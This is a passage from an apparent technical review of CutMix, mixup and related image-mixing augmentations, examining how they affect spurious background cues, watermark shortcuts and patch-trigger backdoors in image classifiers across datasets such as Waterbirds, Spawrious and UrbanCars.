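With the full training set, the package left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged, at 74.3% compared with 74.9% for standard training. But average accuracy fell from 93.6% to 87.4%, a loss that worst-group accuracy alone would miss. Most of the extra errors must have been on landbirds. Waterbirds make up 22% of the test images, and every group scored at least 74.3%, so waterbirds can account for at most 5.7 of the 12.6 points of error. Landbirds therefore account for at least 6.9 points, more than the 6.4 points that standard training lost on all four groups together.

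Without bias-conflicting images, worst-group accuracy fell from 33.4% to 15.9%. Accuracy varied by 4.4 and 2.7 points respectively across the five training runs, so the drop is probably not due to chance.

Roder and Schweighofer repeated the comparison with a vision transformer and found no clear effect. With CutMix, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.1% to 66.0% on the full training set, but the baseline runs varied by 10.4 points. Without bias-conflicting images in the training set, it fell from 21.4% to 19.4%.

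The other two datasets consist of synthetic photographs. *Spawrious* shows four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) in six settings, such as desert, jungle and snow. It has two designs, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version:

- **One-to-one.** Nine tenths of each breed's training images have a background of the breed's own, and the rest have a background that all four breeds share. The test images pair the breeds with different backgrounds.
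- **Many-to-many.** Each breed appears equally often on two backgrounds, and another breed has the same two. The test images swap the backgrounds between the pairs of breeds.

Roder and Schweighofer made the third dataset, *Spurious Vehicles*. It has 4,096 images of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road scenes, arranged in the many-to-many design. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

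| Method | One-to-one easy | One-to-one medium | One-to-one hard | Many-to-many easy | Many-to-many medium | Many-to-many hard | Spurious Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.1 | 34.5 | 71.7 | 81.1 | 50.7 | 51.3 | 9.5 |
| Standard + mixup, CutMix, colour changes | 31.6 | 11.3 | 25.9 | 50.9 | 28.5 | 19.6 | 2.1 |
| DFR | 89.6 | 45.2 | 64.5 | 75.8 | 49.8 | 39.1 | 9.2 |
| AFR | 83.8 | 31.7 | 54.7 | 71.4 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 0.1 |
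| Group DRO | 91.9 | 54.9 | 80.1 | 77.6 | 47.3 | 47.1 | 4.8 |
| CORAL | 91.3 | 43.0 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 54.0 | 49.8 | 4.7 |
| Chang and colleagues | 93.3 | 70.4 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 77.8 | 66.7 | 87.5 |
| AutoBackSwap | 88.9 | 72.5 | 81.4 | 92.6 | 78.0 | 64.3 | 87.2 |
| SAM3, no training | 59.9 | 51.4 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 51.2 | 64.0 | – |
| CLIP, no training | 79.6 | 90.3 | 79.6 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 79.9 | – |
| Qwen3-VL, no training | 72.8 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 85.7 | 81.8 | 73.8 | – |

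The package lowered worst-group accuracy by 22 to 58 points in all six versions of Spawrious. Average accuracy also fell, from 93.3% to 45.8% in the easy one-to-one version. On Spurious Vehicles, worst-group accuracy was already so low that it could not fall much, but average accuracy dropped from 37.9% to 11.8%.

The pretrained models did much better on the dog images in Spawrious than on Waterbirds. CLIP beat every trained method on three of the six versions of Spawrious. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that these models had seen many pictures of dogs, and that dog breeds, unlike waterbirds, are not strongly associated with particular surroundings in ordinary photographs. If so, CLIP's success on Spawrious does not mean that it ignores backgrounds in general.

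### What could explain the losses

Roder and Schweighofer had expected the package to help. They considered underfitting, in which a network fails to learn its training task, as an explanation, but rejected it because validation accuracy on Waterbirds was similar with and without the package. They propose that the augmentations reinforced the network's bias towards backgrounds, but leave testing this to future work.

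The argument against underfitting is good but incomplete. Test accuracy fell by 6 points while validation accuracy did not, so the validation images presumably had the same correlation as the training images. On such images, a network that recognises birds less well can compensate by using the background. Similar validation accuracy therefore shows that the network learned to predict the labels, but not that it learned to recognise birds equally well.

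Spurious Vehicles gives stronger evidence that the network followed the background. Random guessing among the four classes would score about 25%. With the package, the network scored 11.8%, with a spread of 4.1 points over three runs. To do worse than guessing, it must have learned something that pointed to the wrong answer. The background does this in the test set, because each vehicle appears in a scene that accompanied other vehicles during training.

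This still does not show which augmentation was responsible. The random colour changes should make background colour less reliable, as they did in the digit experiments of the previous section, but they also alter the object. A labrador's coat colour helps to identify it, so colour changes could remove a useful cue on Spawrious and leave the network more dependent on the scene. This explanation is less convincing for vehicles, because paint colour does not distinguish a minivan from an SUV. Mixing seems more likely to be the cause there, but it could be mixup, CutMix or the two together. Training with each augmentation separately would show which was responsible.

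As with the confounded digits, the correlation was unchanged, so it cannot explain why the package did so much worse than standard training. The augmentations must have made the object harder to learn or the background easier. Small differences between vehicle types, such as the shape of the rear, may be hard to see in a blended or partly covered image, while a fragment of forest is still recognisable. Ghost labels and the effect of soft labels on steady features would have a similar effect, but none of these experiments separates these causes.

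### Why the results differ

Background predicts class much better in Waterbirds than in CIFAR-10. On the Waterbirds training set, a rule that uses only the background is right 95% of the time. For CIFAR-10, the best rule based only on background colour can be worked out from the colour counts that Chiu and colleagues published. It predicts one class for each colour, for example "ship" for blue, "deer" for green and "cat" for brown. It is right for 2,296 of the 10,000 test images, or 23%, compared with 10% for guessing. A network gains so little from background colour on CIFAR-10 that even a large change in how it uses backgrounds might barely affect its accuracy.

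Bias-conflicting examples also matter, because a mixed image can contradict the background rule only if one of its source images does. The full Waterbirds training set contains such images, but the reduced set does not. This matches the results, as the package did not change worst-group accuracy with the full set but halved it with the reduced one.

However, the largest fall, from 89.1% to 31.6%, came in a one-to-one version of Spawrious, where a tenth of the training images show the breeds on a shared background. These images are neutral rather than bias-conflicting, because the shared background favours no breed. They were evidently enough for standard training to learn the dogs fairly well, but not once the package was added. Mixing may have diluted them, because most neutral images would have been combined with an image whose background indicated the breed.

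The conclusion can also depend on the measure. On the full Waterbirds dataset, the package looks harmful by average accuracy but not by worst-group accuracy. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, CutMix improved the overlap between maps and objects, even though the maps could still include sky. On the Backgrounds Challenge, CutMix lowered accuracy on the original photographs by less than a point, so that measure alone would not reveal that the background gap had widened.

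The same correlation can have very different effects depending on the backgrounds, the network and the loss. *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026) demonstrated this without using CutMix. Hidayat placed black silhouettes of handwritten digits on CIFAR-10 photographs and gave each digit its own set of backgrounds, so the background always revealed the label. In the test images, the same backgrounds appeared behind other digits.

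A small network scored 37.5% on this test when each digit had 4 backgrounds, 71.3% when it had 8, and more than 91% when it had 32. The correlation between background and digit was perfect every time, but more backgrounds were harder to memorise, so the network relied on the digits instead. With 8 backgrounds per digit, two larger networks scored only 13.0% and 26.6%, perhaps because they could memorise more backgrounds. Replacing the squared-error loss with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, lowered the small network's score by 33 points.

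These differences are larger than most of the effects reported for CutMix. Chiu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on small natural images, while Roder and Schweighofer started from pretrained networks and used larger, composite images. Their results could have differed considerably even if CutMix had the same effect on the correlation in both experiments.

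## Small local cues compared with cues spread over the image

The effect of CutMix on a shortcut also depends on how much of the image the cue fills. A background colour covers most of the image, so the share of it that remains visible rises and falls with the label, which is set by area. A small mark, such as a logo in a corner, usually either remains whole or disappears, while the label takes a value in between. CutMix can therefore weaken a shortcut based on the mark but leave one based on the colour intact.

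### A mark in the corner

Suppose the training images measure 32 by 32 pixels and belong to ten equally common classes. Every truck image has a white 3 by 3 mark in its top left corner, and no other image does. The mark fills less than 1% of the frame, but a network can recognise every training truck from it.

CutMix now pastes a 16 × 16 pixel box from a deer image into a truck image. The box's centre is 5 pixels from the left edge and 6 from the top, so clipping leaves 13 × 14 = 182 pixels. The label becomes 0.82 truck and 0.18 deer, but the box covers the mark. If the same box is instead cut from the truck image and pasted into the deer image, the label is only 0.18 truck, but the mark is intact. A colour that filled the truck image evenly would cover 82% of the first mixed image and 18% of the second, matching the truck share of each label.

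About 80% of the boxes that CutMix can draw contain none of the mark, 12.5% contain all of it and 7% contain part of it. Most patches from truck images therefore add "truck" to the label without showing the mark. Many of these patches show part of a truck, so the network can learn from unmarked trucks even though the original data contain none. An evenly spread colour provides no such examples, because every patch from a blue image is blue.

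The mark also becomes a less reliable sign of a truck. In mixed images that contain it, "truck" has an average label weight of 0.68, compared with 1 in the original data. The correlation calculation showed the same weakening for a tiny coloured spot.

Mixup treats both cues alike. If the truck image has a weight of 0.82, the mark appears at 82% of its contrast and the label is 0.82 truck, so the mark's strength still matches the label.

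### Trigger patches planted in training data

Security research has tested small marks directly through *backdoor attacks*, which deliberately create a spurious correlation. The attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to training images of one class, the target class, so that the trained network assigns that class to any image with the trigger.

In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues tested mixing as a defence. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 4 by 4 trigger in either all or 10% of the target class's images. They measured attack success as the share of images from another class, with the trigger added, that the network assigned to the target class.

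| Training | Attack success, all images marked | Clean accuracy | Attack success, 10% marked | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 85% | 57% | 94% |
| mixup | 100% | 85% | 42% | 95% |
| CutMix | 36% | 94% | 23% | 95% |

Accuracy on clean images, which have no trigger, helps explain the result. The target class makes up a tenth of the test images, so a network that recognised it only by the trigger would lose up to ten points. When every training image of the target class carried the trigger, the network with standard training scored nine points below the one trained with CutMix, which suggests that the standard network had learned almost nothing else about the class.

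Borgnia and colleagues suggest that CutMix works by cutting triggers apart. In the corner example, however, most boxes either leave the mark intact or remove all of it, so the unmarked pieces of the target class probably matter more than the cutting of the mark.

CutMix was less effective against an attack that makes faint changes all over an image. It lowered the attack's success rate from 90% to 75%, while mixup lowered it to 45%. With only 20 runs per method, the drop with CutMix could be due to chance, but a small drop would be expected if CutMix works better against local cues than against cues spread over the image.

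Later work continued to use CutMix as a partial defence. The toolbox *BackdoorBox* (2023) includes it as a way to suppress planted patterns. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, applied a label-free version to networks that learn from unlabelled images. This version raised clean accuracy and weakened the attack but did not eliminate it. Combining it with a filter that removes suspicious images brought the network close to one trained on clean data. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) also found that CutMix and filtering complement each other.

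These papers disagree about how mixing affects the trigger. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) warns that pasting can copy complete triggers into harmless images. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) treats this as an advantage, because a trigger that appears with every class no longer predicts a particular one. The corner example supports the second view as long as the label changes along with the image, so that a trigger pasted into a mostly-deer image comes with a mostly-deer label.

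### Even learning of common and rare features

A theoretical result suggests a more general reason why area matters. Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, analysed a simplified two-class problem in which each image consists of $P$ patches, and each patch is a list of numbers:

- **One feature patch** indicates the class. Each class has several possible features, some common, some rare and some extremely rare, as cat photographs may show the face more often than the tail.
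- **One dominant noise patch** contains strong random noise, plus a faint trace of a common feature from either class.
- **The remaining patches** contain weaker background noise.

The noise carries no information about the label, but it differs from image to image, so a network can memorise it to fit the training set. The network has two adjustable filters, $w_1$ and $w_{-1}$, one for each class. Its output is a sum over patches $x^{(p)}$,

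$$f(X) = \sum_{p=1}^{P}\Big[\phi\big(\langle w_1,x^{(p)}\rangle\big) - \phi\big(\langle w_{-1},x^{(p)}\rangle\big)\Big],$$

where $\langle w, x\rangle$ measures how well a patch matches a filter, and $\phi$ is an increasing function with a gentler slope for negative values. A positive output means the first class.

Under standard training, the network learns a feature faster the more images contain it, and memorises noise faster the stronger the noise is. Oh and Yun choose the quantities so that the order is

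common features ≫ dominant noise ≫ rare features ≫ background noise ≫ extremely rare features.

The network learns the common features first. It then fits the other images by memorising their dominant noise. This brings their loss nearly to zero, so further training does little to teach the network the rarer features. On new images with those features, it does no better than guessing.

Cutout sometimes removes the dominant noise patch, so the network has to fit the image another way. It learns rare features faster than background noise, but it still fails on extremely rare features because there are too many background patches for Cutout to remove them all.

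A model trained with CutMix learns all three kinds of feature. Oh and Yun ran a small simulation with feature frequencies of 80%, 15% and 5%, and the table gives the test accuracies that the theorems imply for those frequencies. The simulation did not meet all the theorems' assumptions, but the models trained with each method learned the kinds of feature that the theorems predict.

| Training | Features learned | Implied test accuracy |
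|---|---|---|
| Standard | Common | 90% |
| Cutout | Common and rare | 97.5% |
| CutMix | Common, rare and extremely rare | Nearly 100% |

The proof for CutMix rewrites the loss as a function of each patch's contribution to the output. This function is convex, so it has no false minima, and its minimum can be derived. At the minimum, every patch of every training image in a class contributes the same amount. Intuitively, equal contributions let the output match the mixed label, which depends on how many patches come from each image, not on which ones. A network that relied on one conspicuous patch would overestimate the image's share of the mix when that patch was present and underestimate it when the patch was absent.

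The noise also contributes equally, and Oh and Yun warn that memorising it could harm performance on real images. A later theory paper, *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025), also models CutMix as removing some of an image's features and mixing in others.

Neither model includes a spurious correlation, but the equal-contribution result suggests what effect one would have. Suppose an image has eight patches, one showing a bird and seven showing its background, and every training waterbird is on water. If each patch contributes equally, the background has seven times as much influence as the bird, so the model would classify a waterbird in a forest as a landbird. A mark that fills one patch has only as much influence as the bird. CutMix would therefore limit the influence of a conspicuous mark that standard training might rely on completely, but the influence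 of a background would be proportional to its area.

This extension is not a theorem. If some waterbirds appear on land, the same forest patch would have to count towards both classes, so exactly equal contributions are impossible. Real networks also do more than add up separate patches. But CutMix seems to push networks towards local evidence. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* found that it was the only part of the training recipe that made early layers attend mainly to nearby pixels. Relying on local evidence does not favour objects over backgrounds, since a few pixels of water can be as recognisable as a few pixels of bird.

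### Cars with two spurious cues

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested CutMix on images with one small spurious cue and one large one. Their UrbanCars dataset has two classes, urban cars such as sedans and country cars such as pickup trucks. Each image shows a car in the centre, a scene behind it and another object on the right. In the training set, 95% of urban cars have an urban background such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object such as a fire hydrant. Country cars have country backgrounds such as forest roads and country objects such as cows in the same proportions.

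The car fits in a box that covers a quarter of the frame, and the extra object fits in a box that covers about 6%, so the background fills at least 69%. If a cue's influence grows with its area, CutMix should weaken the object shortcut and strengthen the background shortcut.

The table gives accuracy on images distributed like the training set, then on images where one or both cues are unusual. Each figure is an average over six runs.

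| Training | Usual mix of images | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| mixup | 98.3% | 85.7% | 89.0% | 36.5% |
| Cutout | 97.8% | 82.0% | 87.4% | 26.4% |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 51.6% | 91.8% | 10.1% |

CutMix reduced the accuracy lost to an unusual object from 11.2 points to 4.8, but increased the accuracy lost to an unusual background from 15.3 points to 45.0. When both cues were unusual, its accuracy was 10.1%, compared with 28.4% for standard training and 50% for guessing. The test set has only 500 images, so the 6-point reduction for objects is less certain than the 30-point increase for backgrounds.

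Li and colleagues call this pattern a Whac-A-Mole problem, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Part of it can arise without any change in how strongly the network uses the background. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analysed a linear model in which the car and the two cues each push the prediction with a fixed strength $s$. The network is right when the total is positive:

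$$\text{only the background unusual:}\quad s_{\text{car}} + s_{\text{object}} - s_{\text{background}},$$

$$\text{both cues unusual:}\quad s_{\text{car}} - s_{\text{object}} - s_{\text{background}}.$$

If training reduces $s_{\text{object}}$, the first total falls, because the object no longer helps to offset the misleading background. The second total rises. Alavi found this pattern on a version of Waterbirds with watermarks as a second cue. Making the watermarks random lowered accuracy on birds with only an unusual background from 91.9% to 86.2%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%.

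CutMix did not follow that pattern on UrbanCars, where accuracy fell by 18 points when both cues were unusual. In Alavi's model, weakening the object shortcut alone can't cause this fall, so the background's influence on the prediction must have grown or the car's must have shrunk.

The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) also tests CutMix on Waterbirds without other augmentations, which isolates its effect in a way that Roder and Schweighofer's combination of three augmentations could not. CutMix lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.9% to 47.4%, and the average over the four groups from 87.2% to 74.5%. The supplement attributes these drops to the area-based label, since the background usually has more area than the object.

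Mixup slightly improved worst-group accuracy, to 75.7%, although it also divides labels in proportion to the images. But the comparison used very weak mixup ($\alpha = 0.05$), where the less-weighted image contributes more than 10% in only about one mixed image in ten. CutMix ran at its usual $\alpha = 1$, so the result does not show that blending is safer than pasting at equal strength.

### Watermarks on ImageNet

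Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet itself. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, probably because they come from manufacturers' web pages, but none of the validation photographs of cartons do. To test whether networks use the watermark, they made ImageNet-W by adding a similar line of transparent text across the middle of every validation photograph. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% on the original photographs to 49.4% on ImageNet-W.

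The table compares training methods. The *carton gain* is the increase in accuracy on cartons when a watermark is added. The last column gives the background gap from the Backgrounds Challenge. Smaller numbers are better throughout.

| Training (ResNet-50) | Overall drop with watermark | Carton gain | Rise in average probability of "carton" | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.7 | 40 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
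| mixup | 18.6 | 38 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Cutout | 18.0 | 32 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| CutMix | 14.8 | 22 | 1.9 | 6.3 |

CutMix reduced reliance on the watermark the most, but it also had the largest background gap. The gap widened by less than a point, far less than on UrbanCars, which fits the weaker link between class and background in natural photographs. The supplement gives different overall drops for mixup (12.3) and CutMix (19.5) than the main text, so the order of those two is uncertain, but the carton gains are the same in both.

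The watermark is larger than the corner mark. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, the test watermark is about 216 pixels wide and 36 high, or 15% of the frame. Few CutMix boxes could cover the whole strip, but many would cut through it. If the training watermarks are similar, breaking up the pattern probably matters more here than in the corner example.

The benefit also seems to depend on CutMix shaping the network's internal features. When Li and colleagues kept the features from standard training and retrained only the last layer with CutMix, the overall drop was 25.8 points, about the same as the 25.4 without CutMix.

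### Tests that favour or penalise mixed-image training

Tests that edit images can give misleading comparisons between networks trained with and without mixing, because the edits add patterns of their own. *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification* (Marcu and Prügel-Bennett, 2022) demonstrates this for two common tests.

One test cuts an image into square tiles and shuffles them, which destroys the object's shape and keeps its texture but also creates straight edges. Researchers often take a large fall in accuracy as evidence that a network relies on shape, though the new edges may also contribute to the fall. On CIFAR-10, networks trained without mixing tended to label shuffled images "truck", a class with strong horizontal and vertical lines.

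Marcu and Prügel-Bennett measure such interference with an index that is high when the extra errors caused by an image edit repeatedly fall in the same class. For shuffled CIFAR-10 images, the index was 2.82 without mixing, 2.40 with mixup and 0.31 with CutMix. CutMix training images contain many pasted edges, so the network learns not to associate these edges with the truck class.

CutMix does not appear to shift networks from shape to texture, even though it improves accuracy on shuffled images. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, that accuracy was 13.5% without mixing and 42.3% with CutMix. But on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the two kinds of network chose the shape about equally often (10.6% and 10.5%), and CutMix networks chose the texture slightly less often (23.7% against 26.0%).

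The other test covers part of the image and takes the remaining accuracy as a measure of robustness to hidden objects. The result depends on what covers the image. With black rectangles on CIFAR-10, the interference index was 2.20 for CutMix and 1.25 for training without mixing. With patches of other images covering 30% of the pixels, it was 0.14 for CutMix and 1.67 without mixing.

As a fairer measure, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett propose comparing the gap between training and test accuracy with and without covering:

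$$\text{iOcclusion}_p = \left|\frac{A(D^p_{\text{train}}) - A(D^p_{\text{test}})}{A(D_{\text{train}}) - A(D_{\text{test}})}\right|,$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $D^p$ is the dataset with $p$ per cent of each image covered. A robust network still recognises its partly covered training images, which keeps the gap wide. With 30% covered, the measure was 0.21 without mixing, 0.57 with mixup and 1.09 with CutMix, so CutMix's robustness to covering is not just an effect of the test's edges.

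The same concern applies to ImageNet-W. The watermark partly obscures the object, and CutMix trains networks to cope with partly hidden objects, so the smaller overall drop may come only partly from weaker reliance on the watermark. The carton gain is better evidence of that reliance, because obscuring a carton should not make it easier to recognise.

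## Other ways to mix images, choose patches and set labels

*Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) lists mixup among the augmentations that reduce spurious correlations, and *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists both mixup and CutMix. For methods that pair images at random, the correlation formula derived earlier can test this claim. The correlation between label and background colour keeps its original value (0.90 in the blue-and-green bird pictures) whenever the first picture's label weight equals its share of the visible background, whatever the shape, size or position of the patch.

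Several calculations below reuse the example in which every bird fills a central square covering a quarter of the frame.

### Blending whole images

Mixup gives the first picture the same weight in every pixel as in the label, so the label's correlation stays at 0.90 with background colour and 1.00 with the bird. CutMix halves the gap between these correlations in the central-bird example. Mixup also produces no ghost labels, since both objects remain at least faintly visible.

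When mixup blends two images, a faint object may still be hard to recognise. If one background is blue and the other green, a single background pixel can reveal the mixing weight $\lambda$, but two superimposed birds are difficult to separate. *A Unified Mixture-View Framework for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2020) rejects mixup partly because even people cannot easily tell the mixing weight from a blended image. *SAGE*, a saliency-guided variant of mixup (unrelated to the 2026 paper of the same name), was developed because backgrounds can suppress prominent regions in the blend.

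This suggests that blending could push networks towards colour, but experiments do not clearly confirm it. On UrbanCars, mixup slightly reduced the harm from unusual backgrounds, and on the Backgrounds Challenge its effect differed between training methods. Mixup is not a reliable remedy either. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) added artificial shortcuts to medical images and reports scores between 0.49 and 0.61 for mixup, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

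*Manifold mixup* blends images inside the network. It passes both through the first few layers, which turn an image $x$ into features $f(x)$, and continues with

$$\lambda f(x_A) + (1-\lambda) f(x_B).$$

The label is set as in mixup. If one of the features measures background colour, the method blends it in the same proportion as the label, and the correlation is again 0.90. Blending features also has no clear advantage over blending images in ordinary accuracy. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (Lewy and Mańdziuk, 2021) reproduces a comparison from the original mixup paper. The error on CIFAR-10 was 5.53% with standard training, 4.28% with blended images, and between 4.44% and 5.95% with blended features, depending on the layer.

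### Irregular masks and shrunken images

*FMix* (2020) replaces CutMix's rectangle with irregular blobs. *A Squeeze-and-Excitation and Transformer based Cross-task System for Environmental Sound Recognition* (2022), which applies the method to sound, describes how to make the mask:

1. Fill a grid with random complex numbers.
2. Weaken the high frequencies, which would produce fine detail.
3. Apply an inverse Fourier transform and keep the real part, which looks like a smooth, cloudy grey image.
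4. Set the brightest share $\lambda$ of the pixels to 1 and the rest to 0.

The mask does not depend on what either photograph shows, and the label follows the mask's area. The correlation is therefore still 0.90 for a colour that fills the frame evenly. *FMix* argues that CutMix, unlike mixup, prevents memorisation without distorting the data distribution. This helps when the training data represent the images the network will be used on, but if the data are confounded, the undistorted distribution includes the spurious correlation.

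ResizeMix (Qin et al.) shrinks the whole source image and pastes it at a random position in the other image. It draws a scale $\tau$ between 0.1 and 0.8, and the source gets a label weight of $\tau^2$, its share of the area. A waterbird photograph shrunk to half its width and height covers a quarter of the frame, so "waterbird" gets a label weight of 0.25. Because the patch always includes the bird, it avoids the usual ghost label, which credits an object the patch left out. The patch also includes the lake, so the blue share of the picture still matches the label and the correlation stays at 0.90.

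The receiving picture can still get a ghost label. In the central-bird example, a pasted image at least three quarters as wide as the frame always hides the receiving bird, yet the receiving picture keeps 36% to 44% of the label. If the pasted image always lies fully inside the frame, the receiving bird is completely hidden in about 15% of all ResizeMix images.

Studies differ on whether ResizeMix is more accurate than CutMix. Qin and colleagues reported 79.0% accuracy on ImageNet with ResizeMix and 78.6% with CutMix. Nauen and colleagues found the two almost equal on ResNets, but on small transformers ResizeMix averaged 67.3%, well below CutMix.

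### Choosing patches by saliency

A saliency map scores each part of an image by how much it stands out or how much it affects a network's output. SaliencyMix, Attentive CutMix and PuzzleMix use these maps to get more of the object into the mixed image, but all three still set the label by area.

Uddin, Monira and colleagues (2020), in *SaliencyMix*, set out to avoid ghost labels from background patches. Their method finds the highest-scoring pixel in the source image, cuts a patch around it and pastes the patch at the same position in the other image. The saliency map comes from a statistical detector that uses low-level visual features and no class labels. (Nauen and colleagues describe the map as coming from the trained model, which is a mistake.)

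In Attentive CutMix, Walawalkar and colleagues get the map by passing the source image through a pretrained ResNet-50, which produces a 7 by 7 grid of activations. They cut out the six highest-scoring cells, each 32 by 32 pixels in a 224-pixel image, and paste them at the same positions in the other image. The source image's label always gets a weight of 6/49, or about 0.12.

PuzzleMix, by Kim, Choo and Song (2020), in *Puzzle Mix*, uses the network that is being trained:

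1. Compute how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, and take the size of this gradient as the pixel's saliency.
2. Average the saliency over a coarse grid of between 2 by 2 and 16 by 16 cells.
3. Choose a mask value $z$ of 0, ½ or 1 for each cell. The choice favours the more salient image, but penalties discourage abrupt changes between neighbouring cells and keep the overall mix near a randomly drawn ratio.
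4. Move salient cells out from under the mask, with a higher cost for longer moves.
5. Combine the rearranged images and weight the labels by the average of $z$.

With $\Pi_0$ and $\Pi_1$ for the rearrangements, the mixed image is

$$\tilde x = (1-z)\odot \Pi_0^{\top}x_0 + z\odot\Pi_1^{\top}x_1 .$$

The gains over CutMix on ImageNet are small. In the same set-up, CutMix had an error of 21.40%, SaliencyMix 21.26% and PuzzleMix 21.24%. On CIFAR-100, SaliencyMix reduced a ResNet-18's error from 34.4% to 28.7% when trained without flips or crops, but only from 19.4% to 19.3% when trained with them.

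It is also unclear how much saliency contributes. Uddin and colleagues found clearly higher errors with patches from the least salient regions, but Qin and colleagues found that random patches did as well as salient ones on CIFAR-100. *Expeditious Saliency-guided Mix-up through Random Gradient Thresholding* (2022) also reports that its random mixing could outperform saliency-guided mixing.

Even with a perfect saliency map, the label would still be a problem. Suppose Attentive CutMix always picks six cells that contain only bird. When pasted, they cover 49% of the bird in the receiving picture, but their class gets only 12% of the label. The table gives the resulting correlations in the central-bird example and compares them with those from a label based on each picture's share of the visible bird area.

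| Cells pasted | Label rule | Label and background colour | Label and visible bird area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original pictures) | – | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Bird only | Patch area | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Background only | Patch area | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Bird only | Visible bird area | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Background only | Visible bird area | 0.88 | 1.00 |

With area labels, pasting a patch that contains only bird makes the background predict the label better than the visible bird area does. The calculation overstates the problem somewhat, since a network may recognise a bird from half its body and learn to adjust for the patch's size. But it shows that choosing a better patch does little to reduce the background shortcut unless the labelling changes too.

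### Saliency maps from a biased classifier

A classifier that relies on the background may mark the background as salient. PuzzleMix is the most exposed of the three methods to this problem, because its saliency map comes from the network being trained. If that network identifies waterbirds by waves, the waves have large gradients, and PuzzleMix favors mixes that keep them visible. Attentive CutMix can inherit shortcuts from its pretrained network, though these may differ from the ones in the new dataset. SaliencyMix avoids both problems, but its detector could still pick out a conspicuous background object.

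Some evidence supports the concern. Kwon and colleagues' activation map for a CutMix-trained classifier included sky around an aeroplane, and Choe and colleagues explained why a map for "duck" can highlight water more than feet. *TokenMix* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) warns that salient areas may not correspond to the foreground. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) adds that guidance from class activation maps can be diffuse or inaccurate.

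The risk depends on the kind of background. A network that averaged colour over the frame would have equal gradients at every pixel, so its gradient map would be no higher on the background than on the bird. The mask is more likely to fall on localised textures such as waves or bamboo.

The original papers on the three methods don't test them on data with a known spurious correlation. Kim and colleagues show that an ordinary classifier recognises both classes in PuzzleMix images more often than in images from other mixing methods. However, a classifier that relied on backgrounds could also do well on this test if the mixed images kept those backgrounds.

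Two methods from 2026 supplement mixing with edits inside a single image, which keeps its label. S²-FracMix, by Islam and colleagues, takes salient patches, rotates their salient parts, blurs the rest, and blends the result back into the same image. In *InstructMixup*, Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) add edits from a generative model and say that the blur discourages reliance on background texture. But blurring barely changes a plain background's colour, and a waterbird on a lake still appears against water.

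### Labels from activation maps

SnapMix and TokenMix change the label so that it reflects what each piece of the mixed image shows. SnapMix, by Huang, Wang and Tao (2020), in *SnapMix*, is for fine-grained tasks such as telling bird species apart, where a small wing marking can matter more than the rest of the picture. It cuts a box from one image, resizes it and pastes it over a box elsewhere in the other. It then scales each image's class activation map to sum to 1. With $S_A$ and $S_B$ for the scaled maps, the label weights are

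$$\rho_A = 1-\sum_{i\in\text{covered box}}S_A(i), \qquad \rho_B=\sum_{i\in\text{pasted box}}S_B(i).$$

The weights need not sum to 1. If a background patch covers the whole object in the other image, both weights can be close to zero, which is correct because neither object is visible.

On CUB, the dataset that supplied the bird images for Waterbirds, SnapMix raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 82.4% to 84.3%, while CutMix lowered it to 80.2%. With a ResNet-50, the accuracies were 85.5% for standard training, 86.2% for CutMix and 87.8% for SnapMix. These tests did not change the backgrounds.

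SnapMix's correction depends on which parts of the image the map highlights. With CutMix's boxes in the central-bird example, the labels would have a correlation of 1.00 with the visible bird area and 0.81 with the background if the maps marked only the bird, but 0.90 with both if the maps marked only the background. A classifier that has learned the shortcut could therefore produce labels that reinforce it.

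TokenMix applies a similar label rule to vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares called tokens. It exchanges several separate blocks of tokens, rather than one rectangle, until it reaches the chosen share, usually half. A pretrained teacher network supplies the activation maps, and the label is computed by summing the map values of the visible tokens. Shortcuts the teacher has learned can therefore affect the label, but not those learned only by the network being trained.

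On ImageNet, TokenMix raised the accuracy of DeiT-S, a small transformer, from 79.8% to 80.8%. The new labels alone, used with ordinary CutMix images, raised it by 0.7 points, so most of the improvement seems to come from the labels. But in the later comparison by Nauen and colleagues, TokenMix averaged 73.4% on small transformers, slightly below CutMix.

### Labels from visible objects

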